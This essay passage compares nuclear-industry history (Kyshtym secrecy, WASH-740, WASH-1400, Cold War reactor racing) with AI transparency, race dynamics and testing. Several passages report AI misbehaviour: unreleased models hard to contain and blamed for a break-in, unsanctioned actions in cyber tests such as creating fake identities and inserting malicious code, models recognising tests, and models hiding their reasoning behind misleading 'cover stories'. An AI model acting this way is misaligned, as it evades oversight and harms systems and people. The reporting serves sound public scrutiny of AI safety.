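A CIA memorandum, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), supports only part of this. It advised the Director against releasing an unclassified account because Americans were arguing about reactor safety and waste storage and the agency might "get caught in the middle". It also dismissed a massive explosion in a waste store as "scientifically incredible", so some CIA officials evidently did not believe what Rabl thinks they were hiding. The memorandum doesn't show why the agency kept quiet in 1960, but it contains an error that outside experts could have challenged if they had seen the intelligence.

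Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist, brought the story to the Western public in 1976. He reasoned that Soviet biologists would have used a large contaminated area for research, so he searched their published papers and worked out the location from the plants and animals they mentioned. In 1979, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed more than 150 Soviet articles and agreed that a vast contaminated area existed.

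The Department of Energy then commissioned a study from another government laboratory, Los Alamos. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, accepted that the area was contaminated but denied that a waste accident was the cause. They blamed careless discharges of reactor water into a small river and fumes from the plant's chimney. They were wrong, as there had been a waste accident, which remained officially secret until 1989. They also wrote that the allegations mattered greatly for American waste disposal. The department therefore had a stake in the answer, although that doesn't prove this stake influenced them.

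The knowledge that stored waste could explode if its cooling failed unnoticed did not spread. Hanford built 149 single-shell waste tanks between 1944 and 1964. In *Nuclear Energy* (1990), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Department of Energy still lacked the information to judge how likely a ferrocyanide explosion was in those tanks, and that the department's environmental study had understated the possible consequences. *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue*, by Cash, Meacham and colleagues, dates the work on the problem from 1990 to December 1996.

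Soviet openness would have given Hanford's managers a good reason to ask about ferrocyanide decades earlier, though it would not have answered the question. The ferrocyanide had got into Hanford's waste through a treatment used there in the 1950s. Mayak, Hanford and Windscale were all weapons sites, but the power industry also had to store hot, radioactive waste and relied on many of the same experts.

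### What AI companies and governments withhold

Governments did most of the hiding in the nuclear cases, whereas private companies hold most of the information about AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose about its main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people used their models and what effects this had.

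The fall doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive, because the researchers had added companies and made several indicators harder to satisfy. But an average of 40 is low even without the comparison. OpenAI, Google, Meta and four others submitted reports on their own models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the researchers had to compile the reports themselves for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and three others.

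Some of the missing information has little to do with safety. The amount of computing power behind a model is useful to a competitor, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about whether to trust the model. The hospital would learn more from how the model had failed for other customers, but companies disclose little about how their models are used and what effects they have. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Private reports can help the officials who receive them, but they don't help other companies avoid the same mistakes.

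Outsiders know least about models that a company uses but has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

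The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how representative they are. The evidence that strong internal models exist is firmer. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old. In August, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, although staff used it heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

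Withholding a model from the public keeps customers from misusing it, but the model can still cause accidents inside the company, where agents can write code and use connected systems. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that outsiders learned about late. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A slower release gives staff more time for testing, but it also lengthens the period in which only the company can study a model it may already be using.

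Governments also withhold information about AI. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine powerful models up to 30 days before release. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit organisation, sued for documents about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the official index listed 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, and the government withheld all of them in full.

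The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, including the one for classified national security information. Yet The Next Web reported that an official had earlier said only the cyber tests and the threshold for covering a model were classified, not the framework itself. Officials showed companies a draft and took their comments, but the companies later relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The AEC was also secretive and left an update of its reactor-accident study, WASH-740, unpublished, but a company applying for a reactor licence could read the rules.

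The government has restricted test results as well. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order. Without the rules or the results, independent scientists cannot judge whether the government is testing for the right things.

### Behaviour that nobody can yet calculate

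Nuclear engineers could calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before building it. After taking measurements on one reactor, they could expect similar results from others of the same design. Anyone with the design data and the right training could check their work.

Early nuclear engineers also had gaps in their understanding, so the contrast with AI is easy to overstate. According to Walker, the AEC had little definitive guidance in the 1950s on such basic questions as how radiation would change reactor materials, how long steel would last under stress, and how water would react with uranium. The chairman of its committee of outside experts told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The operators at Windscale were using a procedure that specialists still poorly understood. But engineers could investigate such questions one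 at a time, and what they learned about steel or graphite remained useful for the next reactor.

The developer of a trained model has to rely largely on tests, which cover only a sample of cases. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If customers then gave the agent ten million similar tasks a day, it would make the mistake about 100 times a day. Test results for one model also may not apply to its successor, since further training can change how the model behaves.

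The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The findings show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

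Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by studying the calculations inside it. As of late 2026, they can identify many of the concepts a model represents and sometimes change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening one of them, but they can't yet explain a whole frontier model well enough to guarantee how it will behave in a new situation. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said his field had no reliable way to align AI systems (make them pursue the aims people intend), only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

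Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Mills's sources told her that the most advanced internal models show less of this reasoning, and sometimes hide it completely or produce a misleading "cover story". If that is right, developers are losing one of their simpler ways to monitor models just as they become more capable.

The thesis that institutions produce technological risk explains secrecy better than it explains limited understanding. Large neural networks are hard to understand regardless of anyone's incentives, and a perfectly open company would face the same problem. But institutions do decide whether to use a model before understanding it and how much to spend on research into how it works.

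Limited understanding also makes secrecy more harmful. Medvedev could reconstruct a hidden explosion from papers about plants and animals because radioactive contamination behaves in known ways. Outsiders can experiment on a released model, but they have no comparable method for an unreleased one, so they depend on what the company tells them about its tests.

### Whether safety requires secrecy

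There are good reasons for some secrecy. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth report, an official summary of the wartime bomb project. Soran and Stillman thought that Soviet physicists learned much from it, and they saw marked similarities between descriptions of the Kyshtym plant and American plutonium plants. Their comparison involved a lot of inference, and Soviet spies had supplied information too. But it's plausible that technical openness helped the Soviet Union build a bomb.

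In AI, the strongest case for secrecy concerns the model weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, remove its safeguards through further training, and copy it as often as they like. Details of the developer's security deserve similar protection, as do instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. There is also a case for keeping some test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.

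Little of this applies to the lessons of most accidents. Macmillan's memorandum described the Penney report as a technical document about a defence installation. That might have justified removing some passages, but not the criticism of how Windscale divided responsibility for safety, which contained nothing useful for making plutonium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Atomic Energy Authority, which knew the military secrets as well as anyone, wanted to publish the whole report, but the 1988 Reuters story describes members of the Authority as concerned about the findings. Kyshtym is a clearer case. The Soviet Union could have warned its own waste engineers to watch their cooling systems without telling foreigners where Mayak was.

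Safety information about AI can be harder to separate from dangerous information. An account of how an agent escaped from a test environment may reveal a flaw that attackers could use elsewhere. Software companies commonly handle this by telling the affected organisation first and publishing the details once it has had time to fix the flaw. The same approach would work for many AI incidents, with a delay of weeks or months. Officials would not need to withhold an entire testing framework, including any rules on who must report what.

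When information really is too dangerous to publish, an independent inspector could examine it privately. This requires inspectors who have enough expertise and do not depend on the organisation they inspect. In 1957 an MP asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee of scientists to investigate future nuclear accidents. Macmillan replied that the real experts were all, in one way or another, employed under the Atomic Energy Authority. AI companies likewise employ many of the leading specialists in their field. While testing remains voluntary, an inspector also needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model.

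## International competition and the pace of development

Governments that feared their rivals kept nuclear information secret and hurried development. The usual account of how hurry creates risk is that leaders who believe they are in a race set deadlines, so engineers build whichever design is nearest to ready and have less time to study how it might fail. Each step in this account needs its own evidence, because politicians can talk about a race without anyone working faster, and engineers can work fast without neglecting safety.

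### Atoms for Peace and the first power stations

The Cold War at first held back civilian nuclear power. Until at least the early 1950s, almost all American uranium and plutonium went into weapons, according to American Heritage. By 1953 more uranium was available, and officials had begun to worry about falling behind in civilian nuclear power. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned that year of a "nuclear power race" and said that if the Soviet Union won it, countries short of energy would gravitate towards Moscow (Walker and Wellock 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

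On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped to revive stalled disarmament talks and shrink the stock available for weapons, according to Holl, Anders and Buck's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (1986). The Soviet Union did not agree to pool material, but the plan's name, Atoms for Peace, survived as a banner for nuclear commerce, as Idaho National Laboratory puts it.

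The plan also aimed to raise American prestige. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the peaceful atom as an instrument of American foreign policy, meant to win "hearts and minds". Eisenhower expected other countries to master the technology eventually, so he wanted to use the American lead while it lasted. By 1961 the United States had negotiated 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research.

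Eisenhower told the United Nations that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" (Buck, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, 1983). Yet in 1954, according to Holl and colleagues, the United States had no viable civilian power project, and none of the AEC's main reactor programmes was expected to produce significant civilian power within the decade.

Between 1954 and 1957, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States each announced a "first" in nuclear power. The Soviet plant at Obninsk (1954) was the first to supply a public grid, though it produced only about 5 megawatts. Britain's Calder Hall (1956) was the first on an industrial scale, but its main purpose was to make plutonium for British bombs. Shippingport (1957) was the first full-scale American station. Eisenhower began its construction in September 1954 by waving a radioactive wand over a counter, which sent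 a signal that started a bulldozer 1,200 miles away. Some members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy questioned building a full-scale plant that had no chance of producing electricity at an economic price.

Democrats on the same committee nevertheless wanted more plants. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield introduced a bill ordering the AEC to build six, each with a different design, "at the maximum possible rate". Gore said that losing the race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". The bill failed in the House of Representatives by twelve votes. At their convention that summer, the Democrats accused the AEC of being too slow, too secretive and too cautious, but Holl and colleagues observe that they did not attack the programme as dangerous.

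### How the navy's reactor became the standard

Shippingport's reactor began as a design for an aircraft carrier. The navy had successfully tested a reactor for its submarine *Nautilus* in 1953, using water under high pressure to carry heat from the core, and Westinghouse had started on a larger version for the carrier. The Eisenhower administration cancelled the carrier reactor because it cost too much. The AEC then proposed to remove the naval features and build a power station instead, under Admiral Hyman Rickover and his naval staff. This was the quickest and surest way to get a full-scale plant, and the plant was ready on schedule.

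Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses this history to illustrate an economic theory of lock-in. Some technologies improve as people use them. Designers learn from each plant, suppliers invest in tools for that design, and the next plant of that type becomes cheaper or more reliable. An early lead can therefore grow until no rival can catch up, even one that would have been better with the same amount of use. Cowan writes that people consider light water inferior to other designs, and he attributes its dominance largely to the navy's early adoption and heavy development. According to NEI Magazine, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors, the British choice, had seemed likely to dominate.

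Two other works make a stronger claim about safety. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that commitment to light water blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that this commitment kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. These claims are hard to establish because the alternatives never built up a comparable operating record, and designs usually look better before they have been run for decades. Some graphite reactors did run for years, including those at Windscale and Chernobyl, which had severe accidents. All fission reactors also produce decay heat, so no alternative fission design would have removed the problem that ruined the core at Three Mile Island.

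The United States explored many reactor designs despite its haste. The AEC's five-year plan of 1954 covered five, including a fast breeder (which makes new fuel as it runs) and a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and the AEC later invited companies to build others. But military rivalry had led the government to start funding one of the designs years earlier, and that design came first because the government wanted a power station early. The timing was determined by the carrier's cancellation, which was meant to save money.

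The link between rapid development and safety is clearest in the licensing rules. The AEC let a company start building a plant before submitting final technical data on safety if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. The AEC reviewed the plant again before the company could load fuel, but by then it was nearly finished and any major change was expensive. According to Walker and Wellock, officials knew that the wisdom of this approach was disputable, but they saw no alternative given the state of the technology and the commitment to develop it rapidly.

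This history does not show that Cold War competition directly caused the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor there was the same general type as Shippingport's, but its builders were working more than a decade later, for an electricity company, on a plant several times as large, and they had no deadline driven by competition with the Soviet Union.

### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the logic of such a race into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

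- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is high, a team gains relatively little by neglecting safety.
- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

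Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent. Its AI then has a 0.9 chance of working, so its expected value is about 0.54 and the team does better than before. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety until neither gains by lowering it further.

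That happens at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here it gives 0.5. If one team then lowered its safety to 0.4, it would again win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its expected value would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected value is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

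Changing one quantity at a time, with the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive, gives these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

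The race is more dangerous in every row of the table when teams know each other's capabilities. If enmity is also at its maximum, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. This result does not support secrecy in general, because the model covers information about who is ahead and leaves out the sharing of lessons from accidents. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

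The assumption that the first team takes everything fits nuclear power poorly. The Soviet Union gained mostly publicity from starting up Obninsk first, and Britain and America still built their own reactors. It is uncertain whether the assumption fits AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas a country either has a first nuclear weapon or lacks one. Today's market looks consistent with that argument, since several companies sell comparable models and overtake one another every few months. The assumption would fit better if one developer's models became good enough at AI research to give it a lead that nobody could close.

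In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but any real reactor can melt down and any developer's agent can break into somebody else's computers, so a careless team in fourth place matters too. The teams in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Nuclear engineers could at least estimate their risk, but AI developers mostly can't, so a company that believes its safety level is 0.95 may be wrong.

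The trade-off between safety and speed is more realistic, at least in the short run. Reviews take time, and testing takes staff and computers away from improving the product. But the model omits a longer-term reason for caution. Leaders of the early nuclear industry knew that one bad accident might destroy the business. Hatz describes a later model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

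### The United States, China and the "Manhattan Project"

Most talk of an AI race concerns the United States and China. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Six months later, the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

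US officials have also compared AI development to the wartime bomb programme. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Wright's department posted that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win.

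*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official statements and online discussion in China and the United States after the release of R1. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described American limits on chip exports as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry, and said they only forced Chinese companies to innovate on their own. American officials saw the chips that reached China as a gap in the export limits that had to be closed. Each side cited the other's conduct as a reason to press on.

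Gibbons thinks the Manhattan Project comparison is misdirecting policy, and that the American government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race is a poor way to get either. In *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"*, a Caixin column of October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze objects that the comparison creates urgency and drama but also reassures people. He argues that it makes the situation look cleaner than it is, because AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. The Manhattan Project had one customer and a clear end point, whereas nobody has defined what would count as winning in AI.

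The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent for justifying speed by pointing to a rival. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but an opinion article in Common Dreams notes that this threat had largely subsided well before they finished, and they kept working. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talent and steady research funding, neither of which requires less safety testing.

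The gap between the United States and China in AI depends on how it is measured. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared the two countries' best models by asking people which of two answers they preferred. The American lead shrank from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still months behind the best American ones. Such comparisons measure what models can do, but not how many chips a country has to run them on.

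Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who say a slower American pace would let China win misread China's capabilities. The missile gap was the belief, common in Washington in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, which was in fact ahead. If Vagle is right, America has more room for caution than its politicians suppose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the lead that teams believe they have is what matters, so an imaginary close rival would do as much damage as a real one.

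### Whether rivalry causes the speed or excuses it

In the 1950s the American government was in a hurry to develop nuclear power, but the high cost of plants deterred electricity companies. A symposium of managers concluded in 1957 that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered companies free research in its laboratories and waived charges for the use of its fuel for seven years. By August 1955 only five companies or groups had announced plans to build, and even that number surprised the AEC. Most utilities would probably have waited without the fear of falling behind.

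But the fear did not drive development for long. President Kennedy prioritised a crash programme in space, and federal spending on demonstration reactors, which had begun to fall under Eisenhower, kept falling. In 1962 the AEC admitted to Kennedy that it had paid too much attention to short-term goals and had fostered an industry with too much capital and too little work. Manufacturers' cut-price offers later produced the boom in orders. International rivalry explains the timing of the American industry's start much better than the speed of its growth.

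AI companies have strong reasons to move quickly even without foreign competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than two years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and the competitors that sped up in response to ChatGPT were mainly American. If China stopped all its AI work, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would still be competing for customers, staff and investors. A treaty with China would therefore leave much of the pressure in place. An antitrust exemption that let American companies agree to slow down might reduce it more.

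Rivalry with China affects the rules more than the companies' ambitions. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that the industry uses the story of an existential contest to resist efforts to rein it in. In September 2026 President Trump, who treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, had six companies sign a one-page accord on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, though the accord also calls for outside evaluators and board oversight and leaves room for later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

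One way to test whether international competition is driving a policy or only being used to justify it is to see whether the policy changes when the facts about the rival change. R1 performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed, which was a reason to doubt that winning depended on building ever more data centres. According to Liu and Widder, American officials instead argued that efficient Chinese models made a faster build-out more urgent. If officials call for the same spending whether a rival is strong or efficient, they probably wanted it regardless of the competition.

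Talk of an international race can do harm even when it is an excuse. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which such talk justifies money, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. American export rules led Nvidia to make a less powerful chip for China, DeepSeek did well with that chip, and people then used its success to argue for tighter rules. The cycle also favours one technical path, since investors and governments that have paid for huge data centres have reason to keep believing in very large models. This resembles the nuclear industry's lock-in to light-water reactors, but a company can change a model's design in its next round of training, while a reactor runs for decades. Chips and the software written for them are harder to replace. Engineers in the Chinese discussions noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

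### The risks of falling behind

Some reasons for wanting to lead are good. American agreements to supply reactors and fuel came with safeguards, conditions meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. If those customers had bought from another country, Washington would have had less say over the conditions. In AI, a country with much weaker models than its adversary might be unable to find the flaws in its own software before the adversary does. And if the most careful developer stops, a less careful one takes the lead.

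The race model partly supports this argument, since a team with a longer lead chooses more safety. However, the leader in the model always uses its lead for safety, while a real company can use it to get further ahead, and its investors may insist on that. Everyone in the race can also make the same argument. An American official and a Chinese one may each sincerely believe that the world is safer if their own side is ahead, and as long as both act on that belief, neither gets a lead long enough to use for safety.

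A lead of a few months allows only a few months of extra testing. A longer delay needs the rival's cooperation, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, joint projects and agreements between teams. The United States and the Soviet Union managed some limited cooperation during the Cold War. In November 1959 the AEC's chairman, John McCone, and his Soviet counterpart, Vasily Emelyanov, signed a memorandum on exchanging visits and unclassified information about peaceful nuclear work. AI was on the agenda when Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to meet in Shenzhen in November 2026.

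## Scaling up before operating experience

Manufacturers sold the first large American reactors before anyone had run one. When the parent company of Jersey Central Power and Light announced the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant on 12 December 1963 (EBSCO), American operators had experience only with plants of roughly 200 megawatts or less. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992).

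### Selling plants by extrapolation

General Electric had sold no reactors since 1961, while its rival Westinghouse had just sold two, of 550 and 375 megawatts. General Electric offered to build Oyster Creek under a fixed-price "turnkey" contract, meaning it would also obtain the permits and hand the utility a plant ready to operate. Jersey Central then published a study in which the nuclear plant was cheaper than two coal-fired alternatives.

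The comparison used the price General Electric had chosen to charge, but nobody yet knew what such a plant would cost to build. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the largest American power companies, pointed this out to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and said the price came from extrapolation and unusually fierce competition. Other utilities were less cautious and took the turnkey sales as proof that nuclear power was already commercial, according to The Texas Observer's (1979) account of *Light Water*, Bupp and Derian's (1978) history of the industry.

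General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in June 1966, and Westinghouse followed. By then they had sold 12 turnkey plants by Walker's count, or 14 according to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). Utilities kept ordering without a guaranteed price. Walker's fuller history gives seven orders for 1965 and 51 for 1966 and 1967 together. The American Nuclear Society also gives seven for 1965, though Walker's short history gives four. Energetics notes that utilities had ordered most of the plants they would ever build before real construction and operating costs for the earliest commercial plants became available.

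Nuclear plants grew because size was the obvious way to make them profitable. They cost a lot to build but little to fuel, and doubling a plant's size doesn't require a second site or control room. Utilities were also connecting their networks, so a company that built too much capacity could sell the surplus to its neighbours. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company in coal country, ordered two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each for Browns Ferry in Alabama. Each was about five times as large as the plants on which operating experience was based.

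Manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants by calculation since the early 1950s, with large margins for error and apparent success, so the method was not obviously reckless in 1963. By the late 1960s, however, the biggest coal plants were proving unreliable. One utility executive had hoped they would run like the old ones and complained that "they sure as hell don't".

An accident in a larger reactor is also more serious, because the reactor contains more radioactive material and produces more decay heat. According to Walker, manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1966, while reviewing two large plants, experts realised that a melted core might get through both the reactor vessel and the containment. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) quotes Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that engineers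 could no longer claim the public would be unharmed in every case, so they had to argue that a severe accident was extremely improbable.

They had little experience to support such an argument. The AEC itself kept licensing commercial plants as research facilities, because the law required it to find "practical value" before issuing a commercial licence, and it thought only long operation could show this. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while their caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

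### Calculating the worst case

In 1957, when Congress was about to cap the industry's liability, Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared a report for the AEC. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, was the first official attempt to estimate the effects of a major accident. It assumed a reactor with a thermal output of 500 megawatts, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. In the worst of its three cases, an accident killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and did $7 billion of property damage. The chance of a major accident was an educated guess that spanned a factor of 10,000, from one in a billion to one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

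In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield asked the AEC, almost in passing, to update the study. Some officials hoped that seven years of better engineering would make the results less alarming. But Brookhaven's scientists again calculated the worst accident they could not rule out, this time for a 1,000-megawatt plant. They assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. An early estimate was up to 45,000 deaths, and the scientists then decided to leave casualties out. They estimated the damage at $17 billion.

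A frightening worst case helped the AEC justify public insurance for the industry, but it would also help opponents of nuclear power, above all the coal lobby. If the AEC assumed instead that the containment worked, the estimated damage would be small and there would be little need for the insurance. Commissioner John Palfrey told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for reactor manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish the study.

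Industry representatives urged the AEC to withhold the study, and it did. On 18 June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that an accident was less likely than people had thought in 1957 but might do substantially more damage. Palfrey went along with the decision to withhold the study. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a plant in California, asked for it, Palfrey replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated".

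Walker thinks the AEC's secrecy kept no vital insight from engineers, since anybody could work out that a larger reactor might release more radioactive material. The less familiar half of the unpublished work was a study of probability by the Planning Research Corporation, which the AEC had hired. Using data from about 1,500 reactor-years of American operation, the company concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year.

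That figure is close to the lowest upper limit that 1,500 reactor-years of operation can support. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of none in *N* reactor-years is about e^(−*pN*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is 3, so *N* reactor-years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above 3/*N*. For 1,500 reactor-years, that limit is one in 500 per reactor-year.

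By the end of the 1960s, the AEC's staff wanted the chance of any single type of accident, such as a failure to shut down, to be at most one in ten million per year. Demonstrating that by experience would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 30,000 years with 1,000 reactors. The risk had to be calculated instead, and estimates differed greatly depending on who made them. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put the failure rate of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's numbers "fake probabilities".

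### WASH-1400 and its critics

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much more ambitious calculation. Sixty people worked on it for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, meaning that it estimated the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of a plant's parts.

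Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence. The team often had no record of a whole system failing, so it drew a fault tree, which breaks that failure down into pump failures, valve failures and human errors, for which the team had some data.

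Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts in this way once in ten million reactor-years. Now suppose that both pumps share a cable that fails one time in 1,000. Both pumps then fail about one time in 900, so an analyst who overlooks the cable underestimates the likelihood of this kind of meltdown by a factor of eleven.

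WASH-1400 added up all the accident sequences it had identified and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Most core melts would probably kill nobody outside the plant. The summary compared the danger with that of fires, dam failures and air crashes. It put the yearly chance that one of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

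Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and the NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but the execution poor. They criticised the data, some of the statistics and the treatment of failures with a common cause, like the shared cable. They also found errors that overstated the risk, such as giving operators little credit for improvising, although operators had improvised successfully during a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. The panel could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but it was sure that WASH-1400 had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

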